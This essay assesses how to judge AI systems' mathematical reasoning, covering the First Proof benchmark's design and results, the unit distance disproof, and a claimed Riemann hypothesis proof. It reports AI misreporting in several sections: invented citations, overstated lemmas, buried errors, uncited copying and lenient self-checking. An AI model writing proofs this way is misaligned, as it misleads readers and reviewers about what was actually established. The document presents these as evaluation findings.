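Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, describes such mistakes well in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026). An extra hypothesis slips in, or the model applies a theorem where it doesn't hold. A large amount of sensible mathematics surrounds the mistake, and finding it takes real expertise. Idrissi adds that polishing an argument can make a gap harder to notice.

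A proof looks easier once people have seen it. Wood believes that if the experts who studied the unit distance proof had spent as much time looking for a counterexample a month earlier, they would have found one. She may be right, but nobody can test this now, because those experts have read the proof. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to find a counterexample using number systems of bounded degree. He thought of letting the degree increase, as the model did, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail. He warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. His attempt is the only direct evidence about what an expert would have done, but a short attempt by one person doesn't refute Wood's claim about a whole team.

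The way someone uses a model can matter as much as which model it is. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that OpenAI reported o3-mini solving 32% of FrontierMath at its highest effort setting with a programming tool, while it solved 11% in Epoch's own set-up. An expert who tries a few questions in an ordinary chat window could underestimate a model by a similar factor. Phrasing also matters. At Berkeley, asking an algebraic geometry question in the language of rings instead of shapes could change the model's response, although specialists move between the two easily.

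People also keep repeating expert opinions after the models they describe have been replaced. The geometers' complaint about knot diagrams was fair in May 2025, but anyone who repeats it now should first test a current model.

Many of the experts with the best access have ties to the companies. Ono was a freelance consultant for Epoch, as Scientific American disclosed. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and owns 300 of its questions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Berkeley participants received a $1,500 stipend and their travel costs. None of this shows that anyone was dishonest, and the $7,500 rewards gave participants a reason to hope the model would fail. The larger problem is that companies and their partners decide who gets early access and which results those people see.

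### What an expert's impression adds

An expert's impression of a trace may reveal little about how the model reached its answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts read 200 traces and the written steps drive the answer in half of them. The experts call a trace real reasoning 80% of the time when its steps drive the answer and 60% of the time when they don't. The second figure is high because models learn to write from text by people who were reasoning, so a trace will often look like reasoning even when its steps don't affect the answer. The experts would then call 140 traces real reasoning, and the steps would drive the answer in 80 of those, or about 57%, compared with 50% of all the traces.

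The experts will identify as real reasoning 80 traces whose steps drive the answer and 60 whose steps don't. If they judge a trace to be real reasoning, the probability that its steps drive the answer is therefore 80/(80 + 60), or 57%, up from 50% before anyone read it.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. If an expert approved of 80% of bad traces as well as 80% of good ones, their approval would provide no evidence at all. The conclusion also depends on the initial probability. If the steps drive the answer in only 20% of traces, a favourable verdict raises the probability that they do so in a given trace to just 25%.

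Consulting more experts helps only if their mistakes are independent. Each independent favourable verdict multiplies the odds by 1.33, so ten of them would raise even odds to about 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. If all ten are responding to the same fluent prose, the other nine add almost nothing to the first, and the probability stays near 57%. At Berkeley, Asok noticed an "echo effect" as stories about solutions passed from group to group, so the favourable impressions of thirty mathematicians were not independent of one another.

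An experiment can provide much stronger evidence than an expert's judgement. Suppose that when researchers change a number in a model's reasoning trace, the final answer changes to match 90% of the time if the steps drive the answer and 10% of the time if they don't. One matching change would then raise the probability that the steps drive the answer from 50% to 90%. It would take about eight independent experts to provide as much evidence.

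By the same arithmetic, an expert's verdict is strong evidence on questions the expert judges well. If a specialist accepts 95% of correct proofs and only 5% of flawed ones, one favourable verdict raises the probability that a proof is correct from 50% to 95%.

### What informal judgement is good for

Experts notice errors that automatic marking misses. A program that compares final answers would have given o4-mini full marks for the Berkeley problems it solved by a shortcut, and people discovered the shortcut only by reading the traces. Experts can also improve a correct proof. After reading the unit distance proof, Will Sawin simplified the argument by using a single prime in the construction where the model had used many.

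Good experts also recognize the limits of their knowledge. Gowers began his comments on the unit distance proof by saying that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail, and he made only tentative remarks about AI. He called his estimate of the proof's difficulty a hunch.

Experts' hunches can also become hypotheses for researchers to test. The neonatal nurses whom Kahneman and Klein describe couldn't at first explain how they recognised an infection. Researchers interviewed them about specific cases and listed the signs they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. They then confirmed the findings with nurses from a second hospital and turned them into a training programme.

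Researchers could treat mathematicians' impressions of AI in the same way. To test the remark about rings and shapes, for example, they could write 100 problems in both languages and compare the scores. Someone who wasn't an algebraic geometer probably wouldn't have thought of that test, because it depends on knowing which descriptions are equivalent.

Experts also notice things that benchmarks don't measure. Idrissi finds that models write paragraphs that are reasonable individually but make no overall progress. He says they spend a long time on elementary details and hide the key point in a turn of phrase. He has seen little evidence that they can build a theory or decide which results a paper should be organised around. These are one user's impressions from 2026, but a test that checks only a single number couldn't have revealed such problems. One geometer at Berkeley found it hard to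 write any interesting problem that met the benchmark's rules, so a high score may be least informative about the kinds of mathematics that don't reduce to a number.

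## Tests run and refereed by mathematicians

Refereeing proofs is what mathematicians' training best prepares them for. To turn their verdicts into a measurement, someone has to decide in advance which problems to set, what the models may see, who will read the solutions and how to mark them.

Olympiads have long tested school students with six problems worth seven points each, and graders mark the written proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experienced graders marked models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model in the study earned less than 5%. These results were soon out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI recruited three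 former medallists to mark its own.

By September 2026, reaching this standard no longer required a company's secret model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, to write olympiad proofs. But olympiad problems need only school-level methods, and thousands of past problems are online with full solutions. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, instead uses problems from their own work.

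### From an experiment to a benchmark

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released the first batch, ten questions that had come up in their research. They had proved each answer in about five pages but had never made it public. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that models now search the literature so well that a test of problem-solving needs answers that aren't in it. The mathematicians posted their answers encrypted before the test, so that nobody could read them early and they couldn't quietly revise them later. They kept this batch deliberately informal, with no marking scheme, and said that the questions were not yet a benchmark.

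Companies and the public had a week to try the ten problems. Together, their systems solved at least six, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, a person had picked the best of a few attempts to present. This makes a model look more reliable than it is.

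For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a design in which each feature removes a particular source of error:

| Feature | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Problems that the authors have solved but not published | The model copies an existing answer, or nobody knows the right one |
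| Authors' statements on novelty and difficulty, written before the test | People decide afterwards that a problem was easy |
| Fixed instructions and no further contact | People give hints, as Clever Hans's questioners did |
| One official run per system, on the organisers' own cloud account | Companies publish their successes and leave out the rest |
| Published code, logs and costs | A software fault passes for a mathematical failure |
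| Random animal names in place of the systems' names | Referees favour or punish a particular company |
| Two or three specialist referees for each solution | One reader overlooks a gap |
| Four categories with a written rule for choosing between them | Referees reward impressive writing |

Referees rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. To choose between minor and major revisions, referees asked whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the gap without anyone checking the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

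The animal names hid which system had written a solution, but the referees knew that every solution came from AI. The design therefore could not remove a general bias for or against machines. Mixing the human solutions with the AI solutions would have helped, although the writing style might have revealed the source of some of them.

### The verdicts in June

Thirty referees assessed 39 solutions from four systems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each problem from a single prompt. The other three were university harnesses. ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) and Moonshot (UCLA) also mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Momus (Princeton) used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

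| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

In all, 17 solutions passed, covering seven of the ten problems. According to the logs, some failures were not mathematical. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers, and timeouts corrupted at least four of Momus's calls to its model.

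A journal would not necessarily have accepted a passing solution. Referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in 11 of the 17 passing solutions, and Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have immediately rejected one of these solutions if a person had submitted it.

### Borrowed proofs and new ones

That solution, ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2, bears directly on the dispute about pattern matching. In 2025 the geometer Richard Schwartz published a proof that a strip of paper can form a Möbius band, a loop with a half-twist, only if its length is more than √3 times its width. For First Proof, he replaced the paper, which can't stretch, with triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others, and asked for a proof that √3 is still the limit.

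The published theorem doesn't cover this version. Schwartz wrote before the test that a model would have to either find its own proof or recognise that the paper was relevant, understand it and translate it into the new setting. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct proof unlike the published one.

Three systems solved the problem, all by translating the paper. Without citing it, ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places and kept its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H. This is research-level template use. It isn't retrieval of a stored solution, because no solution to this problem was public, and the translation took some mathematical work. Momus applied Schwartz's theorem directly to the triangles, where it doesn't hold, and the referees rejected its solution. ProofCouncil also had to show that lengths only slightly above √3 are possible,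 and did so with a six-triangle band whose construction surprised the referees.

A proof can also resemble a human one without copying it. Problem 6 concerned a property of lattices (regular grids of points) that come from tree-shaped networks. Its authors had worked on it and a related conjecture for four or five months. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote an essentially flawless proof for $11. The proof followed the same general strategy as the authors' own, and one referee described it as their proof with the "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". The authors had not published their proof, so the model almost certainly did not copy the strategy from it. Shared labels, as in Problem 2, are much better evidence of copying than a shared strategy.

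The most original solution was to Problem 5, which is about a string with fixed ends. Random noise constantly shakes the string, and it gets an extra push wherever its height is zero. The problem is to determine whether the string can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The authors, who took four or five weeks to prove that it can't, wrote beforehand that the push was too irregular for the classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem.

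ProofCouncil proved a new estimate that controlled the push, and then used Girsanov's theorem after all. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. The proof also established a stronger intermediate result than the human proof had. Since the human proof took a different route, ProofCouncil can't have been following a leaked copy of it. The system relied on published tools, notably a lemma by Khoa Lê that the human proof also used, so the new part was how it applied and combined them.

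ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed the same problem on its own. It cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, but the theorem holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it may fail in cases too rare to affect a probability. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those cases. ProofCouncil's success is therefore evidence about the harness as well as the model.

### Where the systems failed

No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, which asks how far one four-dimensional box can be stretched over another without enlarging any two-dimensional area. Larry Guth, who wrote the problem, had needed about two weeks to solve it, spending a third of his time on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially what the model had to prove.

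Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, doubts that the unsolved problems were necessarily harder. She thinks they were further from the published literature in topic and method, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's report. Failure on such problems would fit approximate retrieval, but it would also fit reasoning, since people also find it easier to work near known results.

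The mathematicians' statements about their problems suggest a more complicated pattern. Those who wrote Problem 6 considered their argument novel and said there was little literature on the conjecture behind it, yet two systems solved the problem flawlessly. The proof of Problem 10 adapts a published argument about groups to von Neumann algebras, a kind of infinite-dimensional algebra. That makes Problem 10 look much like Problem 2, but no system passed it. Two found a workable approach but left the central steps unproved.

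Referees repeatedly noticed that solutions were meticulous about routine steps and vague about difficult ones. Problem 3 shows how this happens. It involves several coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the coins that land heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

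Some values of p are easy to rule out. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, one head gives a total of 1/3, so at least two coins must land heads. The chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%, which is less than 40%. The same three coins rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal coins rule out every p between 1/2 and 1.

The difficult values of p are those up to 1/3. The mathematicians who posed the problem could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting it to a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot each gave a purported proof for the whole range, but each proof relied on a key lemma that isn't in the papers it cited. Referees found a counterexample to Moonshot's lemma and noted that even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's would settle another open conjecture. ProofCouncil's proof passed, but it covered only p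 = 1/k and many values of the form 2/k, some of them new.

Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models overstate the results they cite, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Litt calls the models "not very honest", but one can write this way without intending to deceive. A model that can't prove a step still has to write something, and real papers often say "by standard arguments" at such points. The amount of detail is therefore a poor guide to whether a proof works, and one solution that passed also spelled out trivial algebra, (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

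### Penalties for wrong proofs

In June a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, so the organisers introduced negative scores for the third batch, in October 2026. Each referee marked correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for declining to answer, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct. If a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting raises a system's expected score only when the proof has more than a 50% chance of being correct.

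First Proof (2026) reports that every problem had a correct solution from at least one of the five systems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, give the totals for each system:

| System | Main model | Correct | Below 0.5 | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 | 1 | 0 |
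| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, was the only system that declined any problems. It gave fewer correct answers than MerLean, but 60% of the solutions it submitted were correct, compared with 40% of MerLean's. Someone deciding whether to trust a proof may care more about these percentages than about the number of correct answers.

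Ten problems are too few to establish small differences between systems. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra had different results on only four problems, with ProofCouncil doing better on three and GPT-6 Astra on one. If each system had been equally likely to win each of those four, ProofCouncil would still have won at least three of them 31% of the time. This result alone is therefore weak evidence that the harness helps, though it probably does, since it also did better in June. ProofCouncil cost $1,888, about 52 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's $36.

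Comparisons between batches are even less certain. OpenAI's entry rose from five correct answers in June to seven in October. If its true success rate had been 60% both times, the difference between its scores on two sets of ten problems would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 problems. The October problems also had human proofs of up to 12 pages, instead of eight in June, so they may have been harder, in which case the scores understate the improvement.

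Humanize's score of zero is strong evidence that this system was far behind. First Proof concludes that open models lag well behind closed ones in research mathematics, but it tested only one open model, in one harness. Its referees did judge Humanize less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also reports separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

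### How far the referees agreed

The referees seem to have rarely disagreed in June. According to the published summaries of the decisions, they were unanimous on at least 21 of the 39 solutions and split on two. One split was between essentially flawless and minor revisions, and the other between major revisions and rejection. Neither affected whether the solution passed. The summaries don't always state each referee's recommendation, so there may have been other splits.

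This is much better agreement than Inglis and colleagues found for their calculus argument. The First Proof referees were specialists in the relevant field and had a written rule for borderline cases. They also worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions, although they were told to make their own judgements. Their agreement is therefore less impressive than if they had worked separately. At least one referee had a personal stake in the problem. In a review of a solution to Problem 2, the referee complained that the solution cited other papers on Möbius bands but not "mine", so the referee was evidently Schwartz.

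Averages can also hide disagreement. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.67 on the one problem that ProofCouncil missed in October. Marks of 1, 1 and 0 would produce that average, and so would three similar marks. The organisers publish the solutions and the referees' reports, so other specialists can regrade the same proofs without seeing the original verdicts, which would be a stronger test of agreement.

Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Models are less reliable graders than specialists, though this difficulty is a good reason to want models to do the grading. QEDBench had experts and models mark the same university-level proofs and found that several models were systematically too generous. The most generous, Llama 4 Maverick, gave marks that averaged 0.36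 higher than the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1.

Models are especially lenient when they check their own work. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues built a harness called Ansatz, in which some models propose intermediate results and a separate one checks them. When the proposing models checked their own results instead, they rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh checker then examined 206 of the results that had passed and rejected 20. The 206 were not a random sample, but the difference in rejection rates is large. The second check also reduced the number of problems the system had apparently solved from seven to six.

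Repeated checking helps only with some mistakes. The Nemotron system checks each of its olympiad proofs up to 64 times, and accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks produce a verdict and every verdict is an approval. But the same model does every check, so a flaw that it never detects will pass all of them.

Ansatz's own checking model marked the full version's proofs as complete for nine of the June problems, including Problem 4, which no official entrant solved. These results shouldn't be listed alongside First Proof's until specialists have refereed the proofs.

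### What the scores leave out

The organisers screened the problems against earlier models, so a system's score is a poor guide to how many of the small results in an ordinary research project it could prove. For the first batch, they tried about twenty questions on models from OpenAI and Google before choosing ten. In preliminary tests with a 30-minute limit, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the June problems. The screening particularly disadvantaged Momus, because its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had failed on all ten.

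*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this by testing models on conjectures drawn at random from recent preprints. However, the answers to such conjectures may be unknown, so a model could fail either because it is weak or because the problem is extremely hard. First Proof's problems at least have short proofs that specialists have found.

Those short proofs also make First Proof easier than much research. Someone has already chosen the question, found the right definitions and confirmed that a proof of a few pages exists. Some problems also state the result, as Problem 2 does with √3. Abouzaid and colleagues describe proving a well-formed statement as the final and most clearly defined stage of research, and they don't yet have a test for the earlier stages.

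The rules also exclude some of the strongest systems. Only publicly available models could take part in June, which ruled out Aletheia, Google's specialised system for mathematics. The scores therefore reflect the systems mathematicians could use at the time rather than the best the companies had.

Finally, referees judge the proof, not how it was produced. The logs show the prompts a harness sent to its model and the replies, but not the raw reasoning traces of OpenAI's models. In Problem 2, the copied labels happened to show where the argument came from, but a system that changed the labels could have used Schwartz's paper just as heavily without leaving any sign of it.

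First Proof's methods could still help settle how much the systems depend on nearby literature. Before a test, specialists could rate how close each problem is to the nearest published proof. The organisers could then run each system with that proof in the prompt, and again with neither the proof nor web access. If success depended mainly on having the proof in the prompt, that would be evidence of template use. The models may have read the nearby papers in training, so the best problems would be ones whose closest related proof is also unpublished.

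## What new theorems show about reasoning

First Proof's problems already had human proofs, although nobody had published them. When a model settles a problem that nobody had solved, there is no proof anywhere for it to copy. Many people regard this as the best evidence that models reason:

1. A model can retrieve a solution only if somebody has already written that solution down.
2. Models have solved problems whose solutions nobody had written down.
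3. So models can do more than retrieve stored solutions.

The second premise would be false if an old paper contained an overlooked solution, but such a solution is very unlikely to exist for a famous problem that specialists have worked on for decades. The argument therefore refutes the claim that models only reproduce solutions from their training data.

A new theorem doesn't prove that the model that produced it reasoned, though people often conclude that it does. Euler conjectured that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. In 1966, Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin had a computer search for a counterexample. Just by trying numbers, it found one that nobody had written down in almost two centuries: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

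A new proof can also come from a known template that nobody had applied to the problem, or from a new combination of published results. There are about 166 million ways to choose three techniques from a thousand, and mathematicians can't have tried most of them.

*Stellar Colosseum*, a harness that Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) built at Google Research, searches for proofs on a large scale. It generates many candidate strategies or proofs in parallel. Other calls to the model check each candidate for counterexamples, circular arguments and misused theorems. Further calls each merge a random handful of candidates into a new one, taking the criticisms into account. If 128 candidates are merged into 64, each made from five, every original contributes to 2.5 new ones on average. The process repeats until one candidate is left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the harness has produced several new results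 on open problems from published papers.

Search is only a partial explanation, because something has to propose the candidates. If a proof were 1,000 tokens long and each token had two plausible options, there would be about 10³⁰¹ possible texts. Lander and Parkin's computer search succeeded because it only had to look for five whole numbers. A harness that searches for proofs needs a model that proposes good steps far more often than chance would, which leaves open the original question of how the model does that. Lin and colleagues also point out that projects differ in how much human help they use and how much they disclose, which makes it hard to isolate what any one part of a system contributed.

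OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is a better test case because the model generated the mathematics in a single attempt. People then improved the write-up using Codex, another OpenAI system.

### From Erdős's grid to the new construction

The unit distance problem, which Erdős raised in 1946, is to place n points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid with unit spacing has 180 such pairs, or 1.8 per point. Erdős got more by choosing a longer distance that more pairs in the grid share, then shrinking the grid until that distance is 1.

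On a grid of whole numbers, there are eight ways to travel a distance of √5 from any point, because 5 = 1² + 2² and the two moves can go in any direction and either order. There are 16 ways to travel √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Multiplying by another prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of directions each time:

| Squared distance | Directions from each point |
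|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 5 × 13 = 65 | 16 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 | 32 |
| 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 = 32,045 | 64 |

The grid must grow too, or most of these moves would end outside it. The number of points must rise roughly in proportion to the squared distance, so the doublings in the table require 13, 17 and 29 times as many points, and later ones require even more. The number of pairs per point therefore keeps growing, but eventually more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n⁰·⁰¹. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of unit distances is below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

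Disproving this requires each doubling of the number of directions to multiply the number of points by about the same factor. If that factor were always 100, then f doublings would give n = 100ᶠ points and 2ᶠ directions from each. Since 2ᶠ ≈ (100ᶠ)⁰·¹⁵, the number of pairs per point would grow like a fixed power of n, about n⁰·¹⁵.

The new construction keeps the penalty constant by changing the number system. Each point on Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These numbers belong to a number field, a system in which you can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) without leaving it. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. The degree is two for numbers of the form a + bi. If the field also contains √5, its numbers have the form a + b√5 + ci + di√5, and the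 degree is four.

Numbers in a field of high degree behave like points on a regular lattice in a space with many dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane. The directions still come from primes. In Erdős's system, 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). In a suitable sequence of fields, a single prime splits into more and more factors as the degree grows, which gives new directions without larger primes. The simplified proof in Alon and colleagues can use the prime 101 alone.

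In most sequences of fields, the lattice points thin out enough as the degree grows to cancel the gain. In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to build infinite towers of fields in which the thinning per degree stays below a fixed limit. In such a tower, the number of points and the number of directions each grow by a roughly constant factor per degree, which gives a fixed power of n.

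In the simplified proof, the number of unit distances grows at least like n to the power 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. This exponent is so close to 1 that n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for the extra factor to reach 2. The result still disproves the conjecture, which ruled out every fixed power above 1.

### Published ingredients and new ideas

Mathematicians had already published most of the ingredients, according to Alon and colleagues:

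| Ingredient | Before May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting numbers of length 1 in a fixed field | Published |
| Making numbers from the factors of small primes | Published, for a different purpose |
| Infinite towers of fields with limited thinning | Published |
| Towers in which infinitely many primes split completely | Published, and stronger than what the model used |
| Lattices from these towers | Published, for error-correcting codes and sphere packing |
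| Letting the degree grow to place points in the plane | New |

Using a high-dimensional lattice is an obvious idea for codes and sphere packing, which naturally involve many dimensions, but much less obvious for points on a plane.

The most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid also fails. Will Sawin explains that if you replace the numbers a + bi with another suitable field, keep that field fixed and let the distance grow, you get Erdős's bound again. The calculation doesn't suggest that the choice of field matters, so it gives no reason to try a sequence of fields. A model that had only put a new field into Erdős's template would have made no progress. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and changes the field, rather than adding primes in a fixed field as Erdős did.

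This reversal is a known technique. Arul Shankar notes that researchers in arithmetic statistics, a branch of number theory, often fix a prime and count the fields in which it splits. Using a tower of fields of growing degree is much less common. Someone could therefore still describe the proof as applying a template at a more abstract level, but that description would also fit much good human mathematics.

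The model's original argument contains some evidence that it worked out for itself how the parts fit together. The argument needed t primes to split, which gave a gain of about 2ᵗ, and used ℓ other primes to build the tower, which caused a loss that grows like e to a multiple of ℓ ln ℓ. The number t can grow in proportion to ℓ², which grows faster than ℓ ln ℓ (10,000 versus about 461 when ℓ is 100), so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. Alon and colleagues call this "unnecessarily subtle", because a published argument allows as many split primes as needed. A model that was copying the most convenient tool wouldn't have needed the calculation. This is only modest evidence, since the model may have adapted a weaker argument from the same literature.

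Of the mathematicians who studied the proof, Shankar considers it very human and credits the model with original ideas, while Bloom puts more weight on the model's patience and breadth. Bloom was less surprised when he learned that the model had found a counterexample, because proving the conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the counterexample introduces none.

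Jacob Tsimerman agrees that nothing in the finished solution is very surprising, but he thinks it is easy to overlook in hindsight how many choices were open. Anyone attempting the construction must decide how big the primes and the region should be and how much splitting to require, and more splitting makes the fields harder to build. He suggests that AI systems may be able to keep working through so many options without getting overwhelmed. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a team of experts would have found the counterexample, but that nobody had any particular reason to assemble one before the model's claim.

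These opinions are mostly about how hard the proof was for people, so they can all be true. Wood's claim is also compatible with the model having reasoned, since nobody would have called it retrieval if her team had built the same construction from the same papers. Bloom's emphasis on patience fits the idea that the model found the proof by searching, although patience only helps a solver who can recognise a promising approach. Tsimerman's point about choices is the most relevant to how the model works, because a solver is unlikely to get several interdependent choices right by combining familiar pieces at random.

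### Gowers's measure of difficulty

Timothy Gowers suggests a way to make such comparisons more precise. In discussions with his research group at Cambridge, he arrived at an informal measure of a proof's difficulty, roughly

2ᵏ + t.

Here k is the length in bits of a series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. A bit is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. The first term is 2ᵏ because an expert without the hints could try every possible series of k bits. Suppose two proofs would each take an expert 100 units of time once the hints were available:

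| Bits of hints (k) | 2ᵏ | Expert time (t) | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 100 | 356 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100 | 1,048,676 |

The second proof is almost 3,000 times as hard to find, though an expert given the hints would reconstruct both proofs equally fast. This may be one reason a proof can look easy after someone has found it.

For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint would contain one bit of information if experts thought the conjecture was as likely to be false as true, but most believed it, and Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. If experts put the chance that it was false at 5%, the hint would contain log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits. Gowers thinks another generic hint would lead an expert from the grid to other number fields. Sawin suggested a further hint, which was to let the degree grow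 while keeping the primes bounded, but he doubted that it would make the rest of the proof an exercise.

Gowers suspects that the whole series would still be fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem, the number of distinct distances between points, would need a much longer series because it involved several surprising ideas. He had at first misunderstood the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the unit distance conjecture. He was relieved to learn that AI had disproved it, because he could more easily imagine a model finding a counterexample without deep insight.

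The measure also shows the limits of search. If a system could test 1,000 series of hints in the time an expert needs to test one, it would take about as long to find a 20-bit proof as the expert would take to find a 10-bit proof. Ten more bits would make the system's search about 1,000 times longer. A proof that needed a very long series of hints would therefore be strong evidence that the system did not rely on search alone.

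Nobody has worked out k for the unit distance proof, and it is hard to see how anyone could work it out exactly. The number of bits depends on how the hints are encoded. Gowers imagines a book in which common hints have short codes, but no such book exists. Longer hints also reduce the time the expert needs, so k and t can't be measured separately. That time depends, too, on which expert receives the hints and how motivated they are.

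### The Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, according to the hypothesis, all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, and that this would give the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this estimate is off by at most about 550, and it gives similar limits for larger numbers.

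Levent Alpöge's account of how he and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis gives both of them important roles. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him.

The proof is based on Stepanov's argument for an easier analogue of the hypothesis. That argument relies on multiplicity. For example, the equation (x − 2)³ = 0 has the root 2 with multiplicity three. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X, or 1,000 steps for a sum of length one million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

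If he is right about where that suggestion came from, Claude supplied at least one central idea. But Alpöge works for Anthropic, and close collaborators often find it hard to say who contributed what. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist whom Torres cites, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so it also recombines a lot of existing work.

Alpöge had worked with Claude for months, but according to Mowshowitz, the successful approach took about six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November. In Gowers's terms, Alpöge supplied some of the hints. If a proof needs 30 bits of information and a person supplies 20, the model has to search 1,024 possibilities instead of about a billion.

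Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable exposition. Mathematicians could still establish that it was correct without having to judge the argument. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Rubinstein then ran all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel and used a separately written checker on the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. Neither check found an error.

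Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, a human attempt that appeared on the same day, had the opposite problem. It was written for people to read, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument also depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

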